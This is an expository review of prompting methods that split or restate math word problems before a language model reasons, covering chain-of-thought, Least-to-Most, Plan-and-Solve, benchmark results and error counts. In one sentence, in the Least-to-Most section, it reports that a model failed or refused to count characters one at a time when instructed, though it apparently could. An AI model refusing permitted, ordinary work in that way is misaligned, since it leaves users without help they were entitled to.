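# Prompts that split a problem and prompts that restate it before a language model reasons

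## What a preparatory prompt does, and which part of the problem it works on

A preparatory prompt is an instruction or set of examples that makes a language model do something with a problem before solving it. The model may list smaller questions, draft a plan, or restate the problem in clearer words. Researchers have proposed a series of such prompts since 2022 and tested many of them on school-style word problems. The prompts differ mainly in which part of the problem they work on.

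A language model estimates how probable each possible continuation of a text is, and it writes by continuing the text. The prompt is the text a user gives it to continue. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of prompt. A few-shot prompt shows the model a few solved examples before the new problem, while a zero-shot prompt gives an instruction or a template without examples. Neither involves retraining the model.

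Early few-shot prompts paired each example question with only its final answer, which worked badly on problems with several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added a chain-of-thought to the examples, meaning intermediate steps written out before the final answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The original example answer was just "11", and the new one first explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. It replied 27 when the examples gave only final answers, but when they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

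Kojima and colleagues then got much of the same effect without examples, by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step." On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 10.4% to 40.7%. The same model scored 15.6% with eight examples that gave only the answers and 48.7% with eight worked examples.

Two control experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest why this helps. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, one for each character in the equation it needed. In the other, it gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards. Both did about as well as using no chain-of-thought. So the steps need content, and they need to come before the answer so that the model can build on them. This also means that an early error can carry through to the answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed in *Training Verifiers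 to Solve Math Word Problems* that the models of the time had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so a solution that went off course soon became unrecoverable. That is a reason to have the model write something useful before the first step of the solution.

### The errors that were left

*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that calculation caused only a small share of the errors that remained with chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-3, prompted with the step-by-step sentence, got 46 of 100 GSM8K problems wrong. The paper attributed 7 of these errors to calculation, 12 to a missing step and 27 to semantic misunderstanding.

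Wei and colleagues give examples of the last two from a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM model. In one, a 25% fee, a $3 delivery charge and a $4 tip are added to a $40 grocery bill. The model left out the tip and answered $53 instead of $57. This is a missing-step error, a wrong answer caused by omitting a necessary step. In another, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces, and the model multiplied 4 by 6 to get 24 pieces instead of 8. This is a semantic misunderstanding error, a wrong answer caused by misreading what the problem says or asks.

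The error categories are too coarse to assign the 12 errors to methods that split the problem and the 27 to methods that restate it. Wang and colleagues also counted incoherent reasoning as semantic misunderstanding, so an unknown share of the 27 had nothing to do with reading the problem. When Wei and colleagues moved from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to the 540-billion-parameter version, a substantial portion of the errors in every category disappeared, even though the prompt stayed the same.

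The first of the splitting methods responded to a different problem. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, noticed that chain-of-thought did poorly on problems harder than the examples in the prompt. They showed a model how to join the last letters of the words in two- and three-word lists, then tested it on longer ones. It got 84.2% of four-word lists right but only 31.8% of twelve-word lists. The task is hard to misread, so the difficulty was in carrying out a long procedure, and splitting the procedure into pieces is a natural response.

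### Context and question

The differences between the methods are easier to see if we treat a problem as a context, the facts it states, and a question, what it asks. Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Look Before You Leap*, write this as P = (X, y₀), where the context X = {x₁, x₂, …} is a set of statements and y₀ is the question. The model then generates reasoning steps y₁, y₂ and so on until it reaches an answer, with each step depending on X, y₀ and the earlier steps.

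The distinction between a problem's body and its question is older than prompting. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) deleted the question from each problem. The best of the specialised solvers they tested still gave the expected answer to 77.7% of the problems in one standard collection and 64.4% in another. The solvers were matching patterns in the body, often without using the question.

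Patel and colleagues split a problem by position, treating a set number of words at the start as the body and the rest as the question. Real problems don't always divide so neatly. In one of their own, the final sentence asks the question but also states, in an if-clause, how many pens Jack and Mary each started with. It is safer to split by function and count a fact as context wherever it appears.

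Decomposition splits the question into smaller questions or planned steps. It leaves X unchanged and changes the question y₀ or the steps from y₀ to the answer. In Least-to-Most, the model lists sub-questions in advance. In Plan-and-Solve, it drafts a plan, and in Self-ask, it asks follow-up questions as it reasons. Restatement rewords, cleans up or spells out the problem P without changing its correct answer, which produces a new problem P′. Rephrase and Respond, Self-Polish and Problem Elaboration Prompting are restatement methods.

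Two surveys make a similar distinction. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation of Intelligence*, review work on math word problems and separate problem understanding, which extracts the goal and the given information, from logical organization, which structures the steps. Song and Zheng (2024), in *A Survey of Query Optimization in Large Language Models*, mostly cover queries to systems that look up documents. They classify all three splitting methods as decomposition and treat disambiguation, which clarifies an unclear query, as a separate operation.

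The division isn't exact. The Plan-and-Solve prompt opens with an instruction to understand the problem, and a longer version adds an instruction to extract the relevant variables and their numbers, which is work on the context. The grouping is based on the part of the problem each method mainly works on.

Liao and colleagues therefore argue that splitting methods use the problem statement as written, so a bad statement can mislead the model. This is plausible, but they were also introducing their own restating method, so the claim needs a direct test.

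### Ill-formed problems

A problem is ill-formed if its statement is ambiguous, badly ordered, cluttered with irrelevant facts or missing a needed one.

Bad order is the easiest to overlook because every fact is there. In an example from Liao and colleagues, Bobby has 5 fewer than 3 times as many video games as Brian, and Brian has 20 but lost 5 right before the comparison. The model tripled 20, subtracted 5 and answered 55. It should have started from 15, which gives 40. A problem from Patel and colleagues is an example of clutter. Jack had 142 pencils, Dorothy had 50, and Jack gave Dorothy 31. The question is how many Jack has now. The statement that Dorothy had 50 is a distractor, which is an added sentence that has no bearing on the answer.

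In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) searched fifteen well-known test sets for faulty items. One question with missing facts asked about a curve "given parametrically by the equations" but didn't include the equations. They also found contradictions, such as a farm problem with ten stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second.

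Rewriting can fix some of these defects better than others. A badly ordered or cluttered problem still has one correct answer, and a careful rewrite can make that answer easier to reach. An ambiguous problem has two or more defensible answers, and a problem with a missing fact has none. A model that rewrites either kind into a clean, solvable problem has picked a reading or made up the missing fact, so the result may look better than the original but be a different problem. Vendrow and colleagues deleted the badly written questions instead of repairing them, because many had no simple fix.

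The following problem, invented as an illustration, has the two curable defects:

> At the market Mara sold three quarters of the jars she had left, at 4 euros each. She had made 40 jars, her sister is 12 years old, and 8 jars had broken on the way. How much money did she take?

Mara made 40 jars and 8 broke, which left 32. Three quarters of 32 is 24, and 24 jars at 4 euros each come to 96 euros. The arithmetic is easy, but the problem mentions the 8 broken jars only after the sale, which depends on how many were left. The sister's age is irrelevant but appears in the middle of the other numbers. A solver who takes three quarters of 40 gets 30 jars and 120 euros. One who subtracts both the broken jars and the sister's age starts from 20 jars and gets 60 euros.

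Splitting the jam problem might give three questions: how many jars did Mara have left, how many of those did she sell, and how much money did they bring in? The first question is directly about the step a hasty solver skips, but it doesn't supply the number. A model that has overlooked the breakages can still answer "40" and carry that mistake through the next two steps, even if it does both correctly.

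A restatement might read: "Mara made 40 jars. On the way to the market 8 of them broke. She sold three quarters of the rest at 4 euros each. How much money did she take?" This version leaves out the sister and puts the facts in the order the solver needs them, but the solver still has to work out the steps. Restating also introduces a risk, because if the model leaves out the broken jars too, a solver working from the new text alone can't recover that information.

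Small edits can introduce the other two defects. Deleting "at 4 euros each" makes the problem unanswerable. If the problem instead says "three quarters of her jars" and "8 jars broke", a reader can't tell whether the jars broke before the sale, so 96 and 120 are both defensible answers.

### The benchmarks, and how old the scores are

Five test sets account for many of the measurements on these methods.

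- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- SVAMP, from Patel and colleagues, has 1,000 simpler problems, up to fourth-grade level and with at most two operations, which they made by varying 100 existing ones.
- AQuA, from Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, is a collection of 100,000 algebra word problems with written explanations, and prompting studies usually test on 254 of them in multiple-choice form.
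- SCAN, from Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without systematicity*, asks for the translation of commands into sequences of actions, so that "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK.
- DROP, from Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, has 96,000 questions about paragraphs of text, with answers that call for adding, counting or sorting.

The two families of methods don't have equal chances to help on these benchmarks. A SCAN command has no context to clean up, so little besides splitting can help with it. After GSM8K went through quality control, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of its problems had serious errors, so a method that repairs bad statements has few to repair there. SVAMP suits restatement better because 281 of its problems involve an added irrelevant fact and 152 involve a changed order of phrases.

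GSM8K was hard for language models when it came out, although its makers thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of it. By early 2025 the leading models scored about 95%, and some developers had stopped reporting it. Vendrow and colleagues put the share of faulty items at about 5% and describe their counts as a lower bound. The best available figure for 2026 comes from a weak source, the vendor Future AGI's glossary entry *What Is GSM8K?*, which puts every frontier model above 98% as of May and adds that the problems have leaked widely into training data. Models therefore seem to give the expected answer even to some of the faulty questions, perhaps from memory or by guessing what the question-setter meant.

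People also prompt differently now. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain-of-thought without being told to. Vendrow and colleagues left out the step-by-step instruction when they tested such models in January 2025, and they note that OpenAI's guide for o1 recommended doing so. Most of the published gains from preparatory prompts come from older models, which reasoned step by step only when prompted to. For example, Plan-and-Solve's basic instruction raised text-davinci-003's score on GSM8K from 56.4% to 58.2% in 2023. That result is evidence about text-davinci-003, and current models already score so high on GSM8K that there is almost no room for a gain of that size.

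## Least-to-Most: listing sub-questions and answering them in order

Least-to-Most prompting has a model list smaller questions and then answer them one by one. Zhou and colleagues designed it for easy-to-hard generalisation, which means solving problems harder than the ones in the examples. They took the name from educational psychology, where it refers to teaching a pupil a new skill through a progressive series of prompts.

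### The two stages

Each stage has its own few-shot prompt. The first prompt shows example problems broken into sub-questions, followed by the new problem, and the model lists sub-questions for it. The second stage calls the model once for each sub-question. Each of these prompts contains fixed worked examples, the sub-questions answered so far with the model's answers, and the next question. The last question asked is always the original one. For word problems, each prompt also includes the full problem text.

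On the jam problem from the previous section, the first stage might produce "How many jars did Mara have left?" and "How many jars did she sell?" The second stage then takes three calls. The first call should give 32 jars. The second includes that answer in its prompt and should give 24. The third includes both answers and asks the original question, so the model only has to multiply 24 by the price.

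Each call needs only one operation, and by the third call the model no longer has to account for the broken jars. But this depends on the list. If the list had started with "How many jars did she sell?", the model would have had to account for the breakages by itself, as it does with chain-of-thought.

Keeping the problem text in every prompt can make a large difference. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, ran 21 open-weight models through fixed sequences of calls. In one version, each later call received only the output of the call before it. In the other, it also received the original problem. Google's gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of a sample of competition mathematics problems in the first version and 55.5% in the second. A single chain-of-thought call solved 79.5%, so splitting the problem lowered accuracy even when every call included the original text.

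These sequences used the same stages for every problem, so the size of the loss may not carry over to Least-to-Most, but its cause is still relevant. In a three-call version, the first call had to list the numerical quantities and the question. When Bu and colleagues also told it to keep "every relationship stated between them", the loss from hiding the problem fell from 36.5 points to 7.0 for the same model. A list for the jam problem that contained only 40, 8, three quarters and 4 euros would have the same fault, because it omits that the jars broke before the sale.

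There is also a case for showing the model only the current subtask. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare ordinary chain-of-thought with models that solve each subtask in an isolated context. They argue on theoretical grounds that a model that sees everything can learn to rely on cues outside the current subtask, and that these shortcuts fail when the surrounding text changes. Isolation prevents such shortcuts, but it makes little difference on problems like those in training.

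The two results are compatible if success depends on whether the isolated piece contains everything the step needs. Many procedures on lists can pass a short intermediate result to the next step without losing necessary information. This often fails for word problems, because the last step may need a fact from the first sentence.

### A base case and a recursive step

The last-letter task shows most clearly how the method handles length. Zhou and colleagues split "think, machine, learning" into lists that grow by one word at a time. Their solving prompt has just two examples. The first takes the k from the end of "think" and the e from the end of "machine" to get "ke". The second starts with "ke" as the answer for "think, machine" and adds the g from the end of "learning" to get "keg".

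These two examples are a base case and a recursive step. The first shows how to start, and the second shows how to extend an existing answer by one word, so together they cover a list of any length. The chain-of-thought prompt used the same two lists, but its second example worked out all three letters from scratch.

A twelve-word list takes eleven solving calls, and in the last one the model only has to add one letter to eleven that are already in order. With chain-of-thought, the model has to join all twelve letters at the end, and this seems to be where it fails. In all five chain-of-thought failures that Zhou and colleagues print, the model identified every last letter correctly but joined them wrongly. For "pattern, vote, afterwards, solemn", it identified n, e, s and n but wrote "ness" instead of "nesn".

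The main tests used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. On twelve-word lists, Least-to-Most got 74.0% right and chain-of-thought got 31.8%. A longer prompt doesn't explain the difference, since using eight chain-of-thought examples only raised that to 38.4%. The older code-davinci-001 scored 0.1% with Least-to-Most and four examples, so the method also needs a model that can do each individual step.

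Splitting made each step easier, but Least-to-Most's accuracy still fell as lists got longer, from 94.0% on four-word lists to about 74% on twelve-word lists. This is roughly what we'd expect if each call failed 2 to 3% of the time, since a 97.3% success rate per call gives about 74% over eleven calls. Zhou and colleagues examined a sample of 20 failures on twelve-word lists and found that 19 came from dropping or adding a letter while joining.

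Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dealt with that accumulation by adding a vote at every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. Each call received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and made one move. The system repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and it threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted. With OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without special reasoning training, the system finished the puzzle without an error.

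The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose a call is right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ),

and a task of s steps succeeds with that probability raised to the power s. With p = 0.973 and k = 3, the twelve-word lists would go from 74% to more than 99.9%, provided that errors in repeated calls are independent. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the definition of a step in advance, so their result is about carrying out a split. They leave the question of how to find one open.

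### The 2022 results

The table gives accuracy in percent for code-davinci-002 on all four tasks.

| Test | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-Most |
|---|---:|---:|
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8 | 74.0 |
| SCAN, length split | 16.2 | 99.7 |
| DROP, non-football passages | 74.77 | 82.45 |
| DROP, football passages | 59.56 | 73.42 |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.87 | 62.39 |
| GSM8K, 2 steps | 76.68 | 74.53 |
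| GSM8K, 3 steps | 67.29 | 68.91 |
| GSM8K, 4 steps | 59.39 | 59.73 |
| GSM8K, 5 or more steps | 39.07 | 45.23 |

The largest gain was on SCAN's length split, where the test commands need longer action sequences than the training commands. Splitting a command is almost mechanical. For example, "look around right thrice and walk" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". Zhou and colleagues used eight examples to show how to split commands and fourteen to show how to translate them. They chose the fourteen to cover the meaning of all SCAN commands, so the prompt in effect contained the whole grammar. The chain-of-thought prompt had the same fourteen examples but did no better than a prompt without any reasoning, so the splitting seems to account for the gain.

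Training on SCAN doesn't easily produce the same ability. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* reported in 2025 that standard transformers trained on it still failed to generalise to longer sequences. The paper's own specialised model reached 99.59% on the full task.

On DROP, Least-to-Most helped in a different way, by directing the model to the right facts. In one passage, Killigrew married Catherine in 1566, she died in 1583 and he remarried in 1590. The question is how many years after the marriage Catherine died. With chain-of-thought, the model used the date of the second marriage and answered 7. With Least-to-Most, it first asked when Catherine married and when she died, and answered 17. Zhou and colleagues think the gain on DROP was large because most of its problems are trivial to split. They also checked 20 failures and found 13 wrong answers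 to sub-questions, 4 bad splits and 3 errors in the answer key.

On GSM8K, Least-to-Most beat chain-of-thought by only 1.5 points overall. The prompt had one example, a two-step problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples. Least-to-Most did slightly worse than chain-of-thought on two-step problems and 6 points better on problems of five steps or more. The small loss may be because a short problem gains little from a list of sub-questions, and the model can make mistakes in the list. Zhou and colleagues don't test this explanation. The model also wrote the list and the solutions in one pass, so these figures don't measure the full method, which uses separate calls.

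They did test separate stages with better prompts, using several examples from GSM8K's training set. Both methods improved and the difference nearly vanished, with Least-to-Most at 68.01% and chain-of-thought at 68.61%. They attribute this to most test problems no longer needing more steps than the examples. If so, the earlier gain on long problems was largely due to the very short example, and anyone who can supply longer examples could get much of the benefit without splitting the problem.

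Least-to-most prompting works well when a problem is easy to split and the test problems are longer than the examples in the prompt. Last-letter concatenation and SCAN meet both conditions, and the method produces very large gains on them. Long GSM8K problems meet only the second, because the right sub-questions can be hard to find.

For current models, the more relevant comparison is with the problems they saw in training. Evidence is mixed on whether training on easier problems helps models solve harder ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on easier planning tasks and tested them on harder ones. Every method except plain fine-tuning on example solutions helped, and reinforcement learning generalised best. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) tested six benchmarks at ten levels of difficulty and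 found that transfer was limited and shrank as the gap between training and test widened. Both findings can be true if the difficulty gap in the planning tasks was modest.

The form of the training solutions matters too. *The Imitation Game* (2025) trained a model on solutions that work through a procedure in small, regular steps, as a Turing machine does. On most of its difficult tasks, accuracy didn't drop sharply as the inputs got longer. The model also generalised to longer inputs better than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, which often took shortcuts instead of following the procedure.

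### What the method assumes

Zhou and colleagues report, without giving a count, that the model can solve nearly all GSM8K problems if it is given the right split into sub-questions. They acknowledge that whoever writes the sub-questions for a hard problem has already done much of the work of solving it. The result is therefore good evidence that the model could do the individual steps, but much weaker evidence that it could have found them.

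The Least-to-Most paper also reports that decomposition prompts transfer poorly between domains. Examples of split-up maths problems don't help much with a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" To split that question, a model has to come up with two sub-questions, when Aristotle lived and when laptops were invented, though the question mentions neither date. A word problem is easier to divide because it usually names the quantities it needs. Least-to-Most relies on such cues in the question, or on examples that show how to divide similar questions.

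Even a correct split can fail if the model lacks the facts. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) gave models correct splits of factual questions. In some cases a model answered correctly when asked directly but got the intermediate facts wrong when it followed the split. Its direct answer had probably come from a shortcut. In other cases the split helped a model combine facts it already knew.

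Least-to-Most relies on the facts in a word problem being complete and relevant. Neither stage includes a step to check that the problem can be solved or to remove distractors. If the jam problem didn't give the price, the first stage could produce the same list of sub-questions, and the omission would only matter in the final call. The sister's age, a distractor, would stay in every prompt and could even get its own sub-question.

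Another weakness of the single-pass version is that it relies on the model to follow the split it has written. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed or refused to count the 1s in a string one at a time when told to. It probably could have, since it seemed to count them reliably with its internal reasoning switched on. Asking for each piece in a separate call avoids this problem but requires more calls.

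### Training models to write the sub-questions

Zhou and colleagues doubted that prompting was the best way to teach a model to reason, because it gives the model instructions but no feedback. Work from 2025 and 2026 trains models to split problems instead of prompting them to. The simplest method, training a model to imitate a collection of good splits, gives poor results.

Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues show one reason in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026). Their system must find a program that turns one list into another, for example [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. One solution subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them. One model, the decomposer, proposes the next intermediate list, and a second model writes the code to reach it. The right first step is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A decomposer trained by imitation proposed [7, 0,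 2, 3, −1], which matches in three of five places. But no operation in the system's language can produce that list, because the two 1s in the input would have to become different numbers.

Zenkner and colleagues therefore also rewarded the decomposer based on how easily the second model could write the correct code from each proposal. The decomposer then matched the reference splits less often, but the system solved more tasks, including ones that needed longer programs than those in training. The system also solved some tasks that the second model failed when given the reference splits. This complicates the idea of "the right split" in the GSM8K result, since a model may not work well with a split that suits the person who wrote it.

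Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar idea to mathematics. They trained a model to write sub-questions through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A list of sub-questions earned a reward if it had the right format and at least one of several attempts using it solved the problem. They then trained a second model with the sub-questions as hints and tested it without them.

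For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 20.9% before training, 23.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 26.5% after reinforcement learning with the hints. Imitation did badly here too, with accuracy falling to 18.3% after fine-tuning on written solutions and to 17.7% after fine-tuning on solutions that included the sub-questions.

The sub-questions were also very different from those in Least-to-Most. There were usually two, both vague. For a problem about students in two clubs, the first was how to apply "principles of set theory". When Chen and colleagues dropped the format requirement and rewarded average success instead, the decomposer wrote out the full solution to the same problem.

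*Zipping the Thought* (2026) found a similar contrast between imitation and reward. Models fine-tuned on solutions that combined two operations in each step couldn't break the work into single operations when a problem required it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers taught them to do so.

*Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest descendant of Least-to-Most. One model writes at least three sub-questions, then receives them with the original problem and solves everything in order. Reinforcement learning trains both stages. A solution earns a reward if its final answer is right. A list of sub-questions earns no reward if all eight solutions based on it are wrong but another list for the same problem led to a right one. Without the minimum of three, the model stopped writing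 useful sub-questions and went back to solving the problem directly.

Before this training, splitting lowered both models' scores. On four sets of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 5.6% with chain-of-thought and 0.4% with splitting, while the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 averaged 42.7% and 40.2%. After equivalent training for each style, splitting scored higher than chain-of-thought, with 10.4% against 8.2% for the first model and 46.1% against 37.5% for the second. The second gap overstates the benefit of splitting, because training had lowered that model's chain-of-thought score. Splitting after training beat the model's original chain-of-thought score of 42.7% by only 3.4 points. With longer training on the hardest problems, the two styles scored 51.3% and 49.9%.

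Liang and colleagues also checked whether the trained model answered its sub-questions explicitly, one after another. It did so in 72.1% of its solutions before training but in only 42.6% after the longer training, though it may still have been working on the sub-questions without labelling them. When they rewarded only solutions that strictly answered each sub-question in turn, as Least-to-Most requires, the share rose to 92.1%, but average accuracy fell from 51.3% to 45.2%.

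## Plan-and-Solve: drafting a whole plan first

Least-to-Most needs someone to write example splits for each kind of problem. Plan-and-Solve (PS) is a zero-shot prompt, so it uses no examples. It replaces "Let's think step by step" with an instruction to make a plan and then follow it.

### The prompt

The basic instruction from Wang and colleagues is "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem ..." It comes after the problem, at the start of the model's answer, and the model continues with a plan and a solution in a single pass.

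The longer version, PS+, also tells the model to "extract relevant variables and their corresponding numerals" before it plans, and to calculate intermediate variables and pay attention to arithmetic and common sense while it solves the problem. Wang and colleagues added the extraction instruction because they suspected that a model that overlooks a quantity will also skip the step that uses it.

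A second call extracts the answer. Its prompt contains the problem, the instruction and everything the model wrote in the first call, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence with a number, which makes the output easy to score. The second call doesn't check the reasoning.

For the jam problem, a PS+ output in the layout of the paper's samples might look like this:

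> Variables: jars made = 40; jars broken = 8; share sold = three quarters; price per jar = 4 euros
>
> Plan: (1) Subtract the broken jars from the jars made. (2) Take three quarters of the result. (3) Multiply by the price.
>
> Calculation: (1) 40 − 8 = 32 jars. (2) 3/4 × 32 = 24 jars. (3) 24 × 4 = 96 euros.
>
> Answer: 96 euros

The model sets the order of the steps before it calculates anything, so it is less likely to skip the breakages halfway through. The word "relevant" may also help it leave out the sister's age. But it bases the list and the plan on its own interpretation of the problem, so if it misses that the jars broke before the sale, the plan will be wrong too.

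The model didn't always write a useful plan. Wang and colleagues checked 100 outputs from the basic version and found a plan in 90 of them. In one of their PS+ samples, about a runner's weekly distance, the plan was only to calculate the weekly distance. In another, a cafeteria ordered 49 apples and 9 pupils wanted one. The plan was to subtract the apples from the pupils, but the model still calculated 49 − 9 = 40, so it evidently didn't follow every plan exactly.

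### The 2023 scores

The table gives accuracy in percent for text-davinci-003. The average also covers three sets of mostly easier arithmetic problems.

| Prompt | GSM8K | SVAMP | AQuA | Average of six sets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 56.4 | 69.9 | 38.9 | 70.4 |
| PS | 58.2 | 72.0 | 42.5 | 72.9 |
| PS+ | 59.3 | 75.7 | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | 58.4 | 80.3 | 48.4 | 77.6 |

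PS+ used no worked examples but on average came within a point of few-shot chain-of-thought. Its smallest gain over the zero-shot baseline was 2.9 points on GSM8K, or about 38 of the 1,319 test problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K's more complex language may be the reason.

The PS+ scores are somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues tried several wordings on most of the sets and reported the best one for each. On one set, dropping the word "complete" from "devise a complete plan", with little else changed, raised accuracy from 87.8% to 92.2%. On AQuA, though, the best wording asked for a complete plan. Using nearly the same wording on all six sets gives an average of about 75.4%, so choosing the wording separately for each set explains roughly one point of the six-point gain.

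Wording mattered much more on a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone. The step-by-step sentence scored 96.8%, and a plain instruction to devise and carry out a complete plan scored 70.6%. PS+ reached its reported 99.6% with an instruction to work out, at every step, whether the person flips the coin and which side is up, so a human had already split the problem into steps for the model.

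Voting raised accuracy more than planning did. When Wang and colleagues sampled ten solutions per problem and took the most common answer, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.4% to 70.7% with zero-shot chain-of-thought and from 58.7% to 73.7% with PS+. Planning still added about 3 points when combined with voting, and it took far less computation, since voting requires ten solutions instead of one.

Wang and colleagues also compared different parts of the instruction. A prompt that told the model to extract the variables and then solve the problem step by step, without mentioning a plan, scored 50.5% on GSM8K, 5.9 points below the baseline. Adding an instruction to calculate intermediate results raised the score to 54.8%, still below the baseline. They attribute the lower scores to the missing plan, but both prompts also lacked the instruction to understand the problem, so the comparison doesn't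 isolate the effect of planning.

It does show that listing the quantities doesn't help by itself. This may be because a list of numbers can leave out how they are related, which caused problems in the fixed pipelines of Bu and colleagues. Here, though, the model still had the full problem, so that explanation is only a possibility.

*Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) still used PS+ as a comparison method. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found gains from Plan-and-Solve on two newer models, but they were not statistically significant after correction.

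### Which errors planning removed

The error count is more informative. Wang and colleagues ran all three zero-shot prompts on 100 GSM8K problems and gave each wrong answer one label.

| Prompt | Calculation | Missing step | Semantic misunderstanding | Wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 7 | 12 | 27 | 46 |
| PS | 7 | 10 | 26 | 43 |
| PS+ | 5 | 7 | 27 | 39 |

PS+ made seven fewer errors than the baseline, including five fewer missing-step errors. Semantic misunderstandings stayed at 27, even though the prompt opens with an instruction to understand the problem. The share of errors that were semantic misunderstandings therefore rose from 59% to 69%.

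A sample of 100 is small for measuring changes like these. PS+ gained 7 points over the baseline in the sample, but only 2.9 on the full test set. The fall in missing-step errors from 12 to 7 is also uncertain. Even if PS+ fixed five of these errors and caused none, which is the most favourable case, five changes would all go in the same direction one time in sixteen if the prompt had no real effect. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Plan-and-Solve as evidence that explicit planning reduces missing-step errors. The count supports that claim but is too small to establish it.

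The unchanged count of 27 misreadings in 100 is no more precise, since it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 36%. A modest increase or decrease in misreading could easily go unnoticed. PS+ may also have fixed some misreadings while causing others.

The sample is large enough to show that misunderstanding was the largest category of error, but that label also covers incoherent reasoning, so not all of those errors were misreadings.

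Wang and colleagues report that PS+ outputs with a variable list and a plan tended to have fewer calculation and missing-step errors. This is weak evidence that the plans prevented errors, because an easy problem may lead to both a neat plan and a correct solution.

An instruction to understand the problem may do so little because it doesn't make the model write anything. Extracting variables and drafting a plan both produce text that later steps can use, but understanding produces none unless the prompt also specifies what to write down. Control experiments by Wei and colleagues suggested that a chain of thought helps through its content. Wang and colleagues list the remaining misunderstandings as a limitation and hope to reduce them by prompting instead of upgrading the model. The later method Deeply Understanding the Problems targets these misunderstandings.

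Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, argue that the weakness lies in planning itself, because a plan and its execution settle how to solve a problem but not what there is to solve. In their example, a model asked to count integer solutions of 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0 planned straight away, chose the quadratic formula's discriminant, and counted 84. A model that first analysed the problem noticed that the equation factors, giving two families of solutions, and correctly counted 117. Their idea of not knowing what to solve covers more than misreading, since the first model understood the question but picked a fragile method.

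They also tested a more detailed prompt on four models without further training. It told the models to identify the type of problem, the relevant concepts, the constraints and the likely pitfalls before planning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +2.8 points. It rose more only after the models were trained to write such an analysis and use it. So a more detailed instruction to understand the problem didn't help much either, although these scores measure overall accuracy, not how often the models misread a problem.

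Comprehension errors were also the most common kind in a newer study of a different task. In *SciTaRC*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked models 371 questions about tables in scientific papers. They examined 98 wrong answers from the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 and attributed 73% to misunderstanding the question or the table. They labeled each answer by its earliest fatal error and did not count any later mistakes.

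The 2023 count has a similar limit, because it also gives each wrong answer a single label. If a model misreads a problem and also leaves out a step, fixing only one of these errors won't produce a correct answer. A better reading would therefore not necessarily solve all 27 problems labeled as misunderstandings.

### What a plan contributes and what a wrong one costs

Plan-and-Solve makes it hard to tell how much the plan matters, because the same model writes the plan and the solution in a single response. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, St Sauver (2026) separated the two by having one model write plans for another. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a plan of about 100 tokens (words or word fragments) for each problem without seeing the answer. The solver was LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model starts with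 every position of the answer blank and fills in positions over many rounds, so it has to work on the beginning and the end at the same time.

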